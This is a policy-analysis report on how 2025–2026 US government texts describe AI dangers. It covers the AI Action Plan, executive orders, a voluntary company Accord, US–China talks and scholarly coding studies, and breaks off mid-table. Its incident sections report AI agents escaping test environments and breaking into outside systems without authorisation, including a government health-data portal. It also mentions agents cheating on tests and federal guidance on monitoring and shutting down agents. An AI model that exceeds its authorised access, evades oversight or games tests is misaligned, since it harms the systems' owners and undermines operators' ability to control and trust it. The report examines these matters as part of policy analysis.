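The AI Action Plan uses its strongest verb, "mandate", for AI adoption, saying that agencies must give staff access to advanced language models wherever practicable. But it also uses "require" for DNA screening, and asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Some of its recommendations for winning the AI race are more tentative, such as the one to "explore" using location checks to find smuggled chips.

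The strength of the Action Plan's language depends less on whether the subject is the AI race or safety than on whether there is a person to stop. The plan calls for compulsory screening to catch people who want to make a virus, but for models that behave unpredictably it proposes a research program and a hackathon. It does not propose requiring American developers to show that their models stay under control.

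The plan sets no deadlines or dollar amounts for its recommendations, so any comparison of the two sides has to rest on later spending. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the plan, and put its operating budget at $15 million, less than a fifth of that. The Energy Department announced about $1.9 billion for upgrades to the electricity grid, though the totals can't be compared directly because power lines cost far more than software tests.

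### What the agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center checked progress on the plan's 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for 7 and partly implemented 54. Work on 9 was in progress, and the center couldn't verify the other 33. It found the best results where an agency only had to publish something.

The plan's recommendations for winning the AI race had also been only partly carried out by the cutoff. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its program to export American AI but hadn't publicly named a winning package. Agencies had chosen federal sites for data centers, but none of the centers was finished.

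The White House first gave legal force to its efforts to speed up AI development. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out in July 2025 that the first three executive orders issued with the plan covered only the parts that promote American AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that the government might challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge them. Security orders followed in June 2026, including NSPM-11's instructions on reliability and control.

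The plan's strong wording on biosecurity has achieved little. The Wilson Center found no new screening rule with the enforcement the advisers had requested, and no system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Recipients of federal research money still follow a 2024 framework that relies on suppliers attesting that they screen their orders. Some work may be secret, but a rule that thousands of laboratories have to follow would be hard to keep secret.

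The center's review doesn't mention the DARPA program or the hackathon, which are the plan's main response to unpredictable models. They may be among the recommendations the center couldn't verify, so some work may have been done, but neither has a public result.

CAISI did much more work on Chinese models. By late 2026 it had assessed at least six, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K3 in a joint study with its British counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no comparable series on American models. The Wilson Center also found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI.

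CAISI's description of its own work has a similar emphasis. Its five focus areas in March 2026 included spreading American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, but not keeping models under human control. By late 2026 the office promised to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Even so, its staff had published research on AI agents that cheat on tests to get higher scores, which is a small but real case of misalignment.

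The best evidence for Steptoe's reading comes from incident response. At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, Raunak and Cihon began their presentation, *AI Incident Management* (2026), with the plan's paragraph on system failures. The resulting report covers malfunctions and "unintended actions" as well as attacks and misuse, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

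In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) went further. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. This definition is almost identical to that of an own-system hazard. It would also cover an agent's unauthorized break-in, which NSPM-11's definition of an incident could miss.

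The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting them down, and notifying the government. The recent breaches by American AI agents may have prompted these recommendations more than the plan did, since the agencies wrote them specifically for companies that train and test such agents.

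## The 2026 White House orders and company commitments on advanced AI

In the four months before the October guidance on control incidents, the White House issued three texts on advanced American AI. In the first, an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump treated the danger as hackers with better tools. On 29 September he signed both an order renaming the technology and an accord in which six companies promised to make sure their own models don't break into other people's computers.

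### The June order

In the June order published by the White House, Trump gave officials nine tasks. Six concern defending computer systems, finding flaws in software and hiring people to do both. Two concern AI models: the NSA's classified test of hacking ability and the voluntary framework for early government access. The last is for the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions. Under the rules used for the two memoranda, all nine belong in the "adversary's tool" category.

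The rules make this look a little neater than it is. The tasks on protecting Pentagon and national security systems mention neither AI nor an attacker. Their label comes from the order's stated aim of hardening systems against "external threats". A stricter coder could put those two tasks, and the one on hiring cybersecurity specialists, in the row for no clear danger, but would still find no hazards.

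Of the six sentences in the order's opening statement of purpose, two are about American leadership in AI, three are descriptive, and one is mainly about theft by adversaries. Trump comes closest to naming a hazard when he says that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations", which he doesn't explain. The order mentions AI agents once, in the section on crime, as a tool of people who break into computers.

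The final order asks companies for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump also added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of the order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. Warner has a point, in that the government again wants to see models before the public does. But the June benchmark covers only hacking, so it is much narrower than the tests in NSM-25. The groups behind ARI's September letter also objected to a "confidential process" for giving the government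 priority access.

### What "Super Intelligence" does and doesn't mean

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. Many who use the word worry that people couldn't control such a system. Readers could therefore take an official document with "Super Intelligence" in its title as evidence that the government now shares that worry.

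In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump changed the government's name for AI but left the legal definition unchanged for now. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old name "in any applicable setting". The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

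According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" (SI). This is the only part of the order with a deadline. If Congress adopts a narrower definition, "SI" could come to mean only the most powerful systems, and researchers coding documents from before and after the change would have to allow for that.

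The order's two main instructions, to change the name and to define it, are descriptive and contain no warning about what could go wrong. Trump came closer to a warning when he talked about the word in early December. Giella reported that he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". These remarks are about as vague as the two sentences on hazards in the March threat assessment and should carry no more weight.

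### What the six companies agreed to do

The Accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and Trump published it on his social media site, Truth Social. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon did not sign, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, met Trump that day.

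The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table combines those dates with Mascellino's account of the Accord.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems in unintended ways |
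| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 | None |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | None |

Suppose a company's controls include a program that monitors its AI agents' internet activity during tests. The internal team would check that the program is running and that somebody reads its alerts. The auditor would test whether the program would catch an escape, perhaps by staging one. The board committee would hear from both and make sure the company fixed any problems they found.

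The timetable is less demanding than it looks. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The standards due in January are "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company sets its own, though the companies also agreed to meet regularly to work on common ones. If a company's standard is weak and the company meets it, the auditor would have to give the company a good report.

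The published terms also do not provide for telling the public or Congress what the auditors find. According to Mascellino, the reports go to the board. Directors have some reason to want bad news early, since a serious incident could cost the company a great deal, but they also have some reason to keep it quiet.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But he also put his name to the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." In June he had expressly ruled out a licensing requirement under his order. The two positions are compatible, because a law could require audits without requiring permission to release a model. Still, his openness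 to legislation is a concession that does not appear in the earlier texts.

### What the controls are meant to prevent

The Accord does identify a hazard from American systems. By Mascellino's account, companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This counts as an own-system hazard because the harm comes from the model's own behavior and the models belong to the companies that signed. The March threat assessment, by contrast, required guessing who owned the systems.

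The sentence before it is harder to classify because it covers both models' capabilities and their alignment, then lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. This report labels it "adversary's tool", like the similar testing task in NSM-25. The other three layers are descriptive because they are about checking the controls and don't mention a danger.

The White House described this risk more directly in December. The companies are to announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. This is the only danger in the quoted sentence. "Alignment" is also clearer here than in Hegseth's January memorandum, because the White House was writing about the alignment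 of models.

"Unexpected" is an odd standard, though, because a company that has seen its agents escape from several tests can hardly call the next escape unexpected. "Unauthorized" would have been better, since it depends on what the other computer's owner allowed rather than on what the developer expected.

The wording is also narrow. A misaligned model might break into a computer, but it might also delete the logs people use to monitor it, or do bad work while reporting success, and neither of these necessarily involves access to anyone else's system. A broad reading of "alignment" would cover both, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could read the rest of the sentence as defining all it has to do.

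At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement mentions no hostile user, so it is descriptive. It is also unusual because officials gave the public a rough judgment of how serious a danger from American AI research is. They have published no similar judgment of how likely a model is to act against its operators' wishes.

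### The incidents before the Accord

By late September, three of the six signatories had disclosed cases that match the Accord's language about hacking. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their environments. The Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's systems, had become public during the summer.

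The case with the clearest diplomatic side was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government portal in June 2026. The portal held data from Medicare, the national health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

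This closely resembles the invented example of an American agent that breaks into a foreign tax office. The delay of about three months shows a practical weakness in the Accord, at least as the press has described it. The companies promised to watch for such breaches and fix their causes, but the press has reported no promise to tell the victim.

None of the American texts appears to cite the incidents. The June order doesn't mention any, and it couldn't have cited the Medicare breach, because Australia heard about it three months after the order. Press accounts of the Accord and of the December statement quote or paraphrase the warning about access to other systems without linking it to a particular case. Journalists made the connection. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard wrote in *Read the deal* (2026) that some of the executives at the White House had called for a slowdown after "several high-profile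 incidents where AI agents have gone rogue".

The incidents probably explain the Accord's sentence about hacking, which is oddly specific for a two-page statement of principles and describes what had just happened to half of the companies that signed. The evidence that they explain the Accord as a whole is weaker. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and voters of both parties were also objecting to data centers near their homes. Several chief executives had asked for a slowdown that month, and OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. With so many pressures at once, the order of events can't show which mattered most.

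The incidents also don't explain why the president chose a voluntary text. He could instead have ordered CAISI to investigate the breaches or asked Congress to require companies to report them.

### The talks with China

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel makes sense only if both governments think an AI system might do something the other side could misread. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack, and to have some chance of being believed.

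Trump played down the agreement within days. On the day of the Accord, he told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". He also promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and there are at least three versions of what they agreed:

- Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. He had apparently changed his mind about the word, if not necessarily about the policy.
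- Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account, in which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

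Trump's version is descriptive, because a guardrail could be meant for terrorists, thieves or the AI systems themselves. The Chinese version describes a hazard without stating the owner, and it covers all kinds of AI. It closely resembles the line in the March threat assessment about humans keeping control of AI. Bessent's version also describes a hazard, but only in military decisions.

Being involved in a decision is also weaker than controlling it. Bessent's version of the agreement might allow the Pentagon's practice of letting an officer launch a drone that picks its own targets. That practice would be harder to reconcile with China's phrase, "always under human control", although China could read the phrase loosely too. Neither government has published a definition, a list of systems or a way to check on the other.

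China's wording, like an American preamble, is weak evidence of what the government will do, because such statements are easy to make. The wording also makes China look responsible beside a president who talks about winning. The comparison does show that the two governments described the subject of the same meeting differently. Of the American descriptions, the president's was the vaguest.

### A change in description, or an exception?

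These texts arguably mark a change, because earlier official warnings about American systems appeared mostly in technical rules that few people read. Trump announced the Accord with chief executives beside him and posted it himself. The October guidance defined a control incident, and in December the White House again mentioned models that get into systems unexpectedly. In ten weeks the government endorsed more explicit descriptions of this hazard than the intelligence agencies had published in the previous ten years.

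The hazard was mentioned in one sentence of a promise by companies, but nearly everything else that happened on 29 September favoured pressing ahead with AI. In his speech, Trump described AI as a contest between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

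The division also corresponds to whether the documents are binding. The June order, which binds officials, describes the danger as an attacker. NSPM-11 also binds officials and requires controllable AI, but only in the systems that security agencies adopt. Descriptions of a commercial American model getting out of control appear in voluntary guidance, the Accord and remarks after a summit, none of which requires anyone to act. So far, these descriptions look more like an exception than a change. They may only reflect who took part, since a text written with AI developers will naturally mention problems that developers have.

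Jay Clayton, who now holds Tulsi Gabbard's former post as Director of National Intelligence, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force whose officials met the companies in December. He is therefore responsible both for the next Annual Threat Assessment and for following up on the companies' promises. His appointment could bring the same description into the other documents. The assessment is due by law on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

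## What published studies of the wording found

Several groups of scholars have studied how American officials write about AI, some using hundreds of documents. Their results are a useful check on sentence counts because they chose other texts and used other methods. The check is rough, though, because some of the most precise-looking figures are based on very little text.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

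Much of this work uses securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, three scholars of international relations, set out in 1998. They wanted to know what happens when someone in authority calls a problem a matter of security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory to AI and describe its parts:

- a speaker who presents the issue as a threat
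- something valuable to protect, traditionally the country
- a danger to its survival
- exceptional measures that go beyond normal politics
- an audience that accepts or rejects the case for those measures

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 fits this outline fairly well. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was the main speaker, and the armed forces needed protection from a supplier that might veto a use of its AI during a war. The exceptional measure was labeling an American company a supply-chain risk, as if a foreign power had influence over it. The audience included the president, who sided with the Pentagon, and a court, which Anthropic asked to reject the label. The danger to survival is the part that fits worst, because the country could presumably survive losing one supplier.

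Making this kind of case is a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if it persuades the audience. The danger may be real or imaginary. Wæver warned in 1993 that governments could use such language to expand their power without good reason.

Official documents contain the speaker's argument but seldom show whether Congress, voters or companies accepted it. A researcher who reads only documents can therefore find attempts at securitization but can't tell which ones worked. Companies can make these arguments too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The intelligence agencies also give 2030 as the date for China's ambition.

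### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Much official writing about security mentions no enemy and declares no emergency. To account for such writing, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow a three-way division that Mark Rhinard and colleagues used for climate policy. The AI examples in the last row are invented.

| | Threat-based language | Risk-based language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
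| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that officials can measure and adjust |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions, such as safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |
| Example | Chinese AI agents are about to cripple American banks, so the government must take over the data centers | Any AI agent might misbehave, so banks should test theirs and be able to shut them off | Audits of AI agents would cost banks money, so Congress should compare the costs with the benefits |

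Describing an issue as a threat can let officials bypass normal decision-making and take money from other priorities. Describing it as a risk avoids the sense of emergency, but can leave people feeling vaguely and permanently insecure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based language for AI, and would like governments to move from there toward handling it through ordinary politics.

This division resembles the one between threats and hazards, but it sorts dangers by the response they seem to call for rather than by their cause. A rule that DNA suppliers must screen their customers is a precaution, so it counts as risk-based, even though its purpose is to stop terrorists. A coder sorting by who causes the harm would put it under "adversary's tool". The division also has no separate category for the race description. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat talk of an arms race as one driver of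 threat-based language, so they combine two descriptions that are separate in sentence counts.

### When humanity is what needs protecting

Buzan and Wæver used the term macrosecuritization for presenting something as a threat to more than a single country. For AI, the threat is usually to humanity. In a well-known example from 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

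Such appeals have a poor record. Nathan Sears studied earlier ones and concluded that they failed mainly because great powers put their rivalry first. Buzan and Wæver observed that people are more durably attached to countries and civilizations, which can define themselves against outsiders, than to humanity as a whole.

Measures at one level can still help at the other. If Washington protected Americans by making AI companies limit what their models reveal about biological weapons, people elsewhere would be safer too. Protecting model weights better against Chinese theft would also keep them from terrorists. But a government that mainly fears losing a race may take less care and spend more. In the extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, one country might attack another's data centers to stop it from gaining a permanent lead.

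Among the threat assessments, the 2026 edition comes closest to macrosecuritization, which means presenting a danger as a threat to all humanity, because the agencies wrote that "humans" must keep control of the machines and named no country. In her testimony, Tulsi Gabbard presented the danger as a national one by naming Americans as the victims.

### Twenty-five texts from three kinds of speaker

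Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 "speech acts", meaning official documents or public statements, from US government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labeled passages with 30 codes, starting from a list based on the theory and adding more after a first reading. The most common codes were security (1,367 uses), risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575) and regulation (457). They also counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

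| Code | Total uses | With security | With control | With regulation | With militarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 145 | 106 | 66 | 27 |
| Threat | 383 | 90 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| Adversary | 255 | 25 | 13 | 1 | 18 |
| Catastrophic | Not given | 29 | 41 | 19 | 0 |

These figures support the idea of two vocabularies. Regulation comes up in about 6% of the uses of "risk" and 2% of the uses of "threat". Security comes up in 13% of the uses of "risk" and 23% of the uses of "threat". Adversaries appear alongside militarization 18 times and alongside regulation once.

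The result for "control" is less reliable. The code occurs with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" only 13 times. These counts are weak evidence that American officials worry more about losing control of AI than about enemies, because they combine officials' statements with those of scientists and journalists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that the urgency of "catastrophic" in the scientists' statements doesn't appear in domestic government documents, so most of the 41 cases probably come from outside the government. The article also doesn't include a codebook, so "control" might mean human control, arms control or export controls.

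Pooling the texts also gives longer ones more influence on the results. One text, a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, refers to China 696 times by the researchers' count. Another, the Center for AI Safety's statement, is 22 words long.

Single words are a poor guide to the categories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it invokes extinction and nuclear war, although it uses the word "risk" and never "threat". Their judgment is reasonable, but another reader could disagree, and they report no test of whether two coders would assign the same labels.

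Their selection of government texts also affects the result. They searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Documents chosen this way will contain a lot of security language, so the finding that only two of the 25 texts read like ordinary politics is weak evidence about federal writing on AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, which finds themes of opportunity, risk and control in 44 academic, policy and media documents, has the same problem of combining different kinds of speakers.

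### Which agencies talk about threats

Comparing single documents avoids the pooling problem. In Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, regulation makes up 20.32% of all the codes and militarization 1.60%. In the commission's report, militarization has the larger share, at 10.67%, compared with 3.34% for regulation.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that civilian departments mostly write about AI as a risk to manage, while security and defense bodies write about threats. They attribute this to the institutions' jobs, since civilian departments have rules and routines that can absorb an alarming new problem, while defense bodies exist to deal with hostile states. They also consider whether the president matters more, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's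 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government reads more like risk management.

One of their examples shows that a high share of codes can reflect a report's subject rather than its author's attitude. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, militarization accounts for 43.7% of the codes, the highest figure they give. The Service writes background papers for members of both parties, and this one is about AI and national security, so it would discuss military uses on almost every page even if its author thought the danger was small.

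The threat assessments are evidence that the wording depends more on the institution than on the president. The 2024 edition, published four months after Biden's risk-based executive order, had no hazard sentences, while the 2026 edition, published under Trump, had two.

The issuing agency doesn't fully explain a document's wording, however. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is full of risk-based language, even though it comes from a defense body. In this case, the document's purpose is a better guide to its wording than the agency that issued it.

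Intelligence professionals also discuss AI differently among themselves than in the annual threat assessment. *From Technological Disruption to Institutionalised Assimilation* (2026), a computer-aided study of a 2025 research summit at the US Intelligence University, describes AI as something for intelligence organizations to adopt, measure and train people to use. Every sentence on AI in the 2025 threat assessment was about China or Russia.

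### The words near "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They argue that each government recasts the danger of AI as something its institutions are already equipped to handle. In their account, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to improve, and China treats it as a matter of social stability. If so, governments that agree on "AI safety" may mean different things by it, a condition Guo and Zhang call "structural incommensurability".

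Their evidence comes from word networks. A program moves a window of 15 words along the text, one word at a time, and records which words appear in the same window. It then scores each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means that the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together.

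In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" are "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the European texts, the closest word is "health" (0.517). In the Chinese texts, "stability" (0.242) is closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that Americans treat safety as an engineering property.

The American result is much weaker than it looks from the decimals. A word that occurs once, away from the ends of the text, falls into exactly 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" are each in 15 windows, so each almost certainly occurs once in all the American texts. "Robustness" shares 14 of its windows with "safety", as two neighboring words would.

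The published scores imply about 2,012 windows in total, of which 280 contain "safety". For "robustness", the numerator is then 2.75 and the denominator 7.17, which gives a score of 0.383. The calculation is correct, but it is based mainly on a single use of "robustness".

The measure also gives rare words higher scores. "Harm" appears in 147 of the 280 "safety" windows, more than any other word in the list and about 1.6 times as many as chance would predict. It scores only 0.18 because it also appears in many other places. A reader who looked only at the number of shared windows would conclude that American officials understand safety mainly as protection from harm. The European finding is better supported, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows.

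The windows may also cover more of the original text than they seem to. The 49 main terms in the American network occur 1,934 times in total, which is close to the number of windows. This suggests that Guo and Zhang removed most other words before running the program, so two "neighboring" words could have been a sentence or more apart in the original.

Guo and Zhang name only one of their American documents, Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump's administration has since rescinded, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan*. Without a list, readers can't tell how many of the others are still in force. Their vocabulary looks like that of civil rights guidance. The most common term is "automated system", with 209 uses, and "rights", "privacy" and "discrimination" are also frequent, while "China" and "adversary" are not among the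 49 terms. The wording resembles Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, though that came out in 2022, before the study's period.

The conclusion about engineering may still be right, since it fits NSPM-11's demands for reliability and robustness. But that memorandum never uses the word "safety", so a program looking for words close to "safety" would find nothing in it. Closeness also doesn't show how a writer thinks two words are related. For example, "robustness guarantees safety" and "robustness never guarantees safety" would get similar scores.

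Other researchers doubt that the two governments differ so much. Just Security argues that American and Chinese policy have recently converged on faster adoption, support for exports and open-source AI, and managing risks without slowing development. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* compares American states with Chinese regions and reports common ground in 200 policy documents from before August 2024. These findings don't refute Guo and Zhang, since two governments can have similar plans and still mean different things by "safety".

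### Trust and manageable risks

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, read 31 American, Chinese and European documents from 2015 to 2023. Eleven are American, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Seven of the eleven date from 2018 to 2020, during Trump's first term.

Schmid and colleagues use the idea of ontological security, which is a government's or a person's confidence in who they are, as distinct from physical safety. On this view, an AI strategy reassures both officials and the public that the state can still protect people in a changing world. The study found that all three governments present AI as a tool for meeting people's needs, treat its risks as manageable, and regard it as a military capability. The governments trust the technology but still see rival governments that have it as potential threats.

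In the American texts, the remedies for AI's faults are mostly testing, training and better explanations of what a system is doing. The White House science office wrote in 2020 that not using AI because of possible harms "could be just as problematic". Hegseth made a stronger version of the same argument in January 2026, when he claimed that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The argument therefore existed well before the current administration.

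The finding about manageable risks is plausible but hard to test. Governments write policies to explain what they will do about a problem, so nearly any policy makes its problem look manageable. Schmid and colleagues would have needed documents about another technology to find out whether AI is unusual in this respect. The Pentagon's directive fits their description, since it aims to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels".

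The directive in their collection includes both ethics principles and a requirement for human judgment, so it fits some of their contrasts less well. They write that the United States has no specific framework for ethical problems with AI, and that the EU stresses human control in a way the other two don't.

Two researchers each coded half the documents and discussed unclear cases afterward. No document had two coders, so their rate of agreement cannot be calculated.

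### Hundreds of documents sorted by AI

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of 684 federal documents from Georgetown University's AGORA database, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each document for 24 risks. A document scored higher on a risk if it described safeguards in some detail than if it mentioned the risk briefly.

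| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
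| Interactions among several AI agents | 9 | 1% | 1 |

The table separates AI that works badly from AI that pursues its own goals, two dangers that a single hazard category combines. Federal documents are about seven times as likely to mention the first as the second. In contrast, both of the intelligence agencies' hazard sentences in 2026 were about human control rather than ordinary malfunctions.

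In this scheme, "competitive dynamics" means the risk that competitors will cut corners and release unsafe AI, which is almost the opposite of the warning that America might fall behind. It seems unlikely that 251 federal documents warn about cutting corners. The model may have counted many ordinary statements about competing with China, but this can't be checked from the published totals.

Before the main run, the project compared several models with human experts on six documents, which is far too few to test how well a model recognizes a rare risk. If 6% of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, a random six would have about a 70% chance of containing no example. In that case, good agreement with the experts would not show whether the model can recognize one.

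The collection also includes bills that never became law, so it shows more about what officials and legislators wrote about than what the government decided. AGORA takes documents that deal directly with AI, which probably excludes most threat assessments, since they give AI only a few sentences. Hung and colleagues warn that secret documents are missing and that general laws may cover some of the gaps.

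Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, compared the meaning of texts without assigning each text to a single category. They split 91 policies into overlapping passages of 200 words and had a language model measure how closely each passage matched written descriptions of five policy goals. They then tried the method on another 883 documents from AGORA.

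The 20 policies that Carvão and colleagues had chosen as examples of safety scored an average of 53.3 out of 100 on safety and 54.7 on national security. They treat this overlap as a finding about AI policy, and to some extent it must be, because defending a model from hackers serves both goals. But some of the overlap comes from their including cybersecurity in the descriptions of both safety and national security. They also acknowledge that this kind of model tends to squeeze scores into a narrow range.

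More fundamentally, the scores measure only whether a topic is present, not what the policy does about it. A sentence in Trump's June 2026 order rules out mandatory licensing, but a system like this could score it as highly relevant to licensing.

### The Action Plan and newer documents

Most of these collections end before the documents that now matter most. Hung and colleagues' collection ends three days before the 2026 National Defense Strategy came out and more than four months before NSPM-11. CSIS and DefenseScoop counted words and subjects in the defense strategy, but they weren't studying how it describes the dangers of AI.

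The 2025 Action Plan has received a little more attention. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, which groups national AI strategies by their text, puts the plan in a "Growth-oriented" group. That agrees with the count of the plan's policy areas, most of which concern the race. Spill adds that the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would belong elsewhere on the map, so one document shouldn't be treated as a country's position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also contrasts the plan and Trump's first AI order with a more careful later approach, a change that a study whose texts end in 2025 would miss.

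### Comparing the studies with sentence counts

Warnings about AI that escapes control or pursues its own aims are uncommon in federal documents, whether researchers count sentences, tasks or whole documents. Hung and colleagues found them in 6% of documents. Own-system hazards of every kind account for 4% of the tasks in NSM-25 and none of the AI sentences in the 2024 and 2025 threat assessments. The percentages aren't comparable, because Hung and colleagues count a 200-page law with one relevant sentence as a whole document.

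The studies also support the view that writers concerned with foreign enemies describe AI in terms of those enemies, though part of this pattern may have little to do with AI. *The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, an AI-assisted study of official statements, finds that American language about China turned hostile in March 2018 and stayed that way. A rise in mentions of adversaries after that date could reflect this general change in tone, so any count of AI sentences should be compared with sentences in the same documents about other subjects, such as Chinese ships or trade.

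Elsewhere the studies' numbers measure different things, so each method would give a different result for the 2026 threat assessment's remark about humans keeping control of machines.

| Method | Likely result for this remark |
|---|---|
| Sentence count | One hazard, with the owner of the machines unstated |
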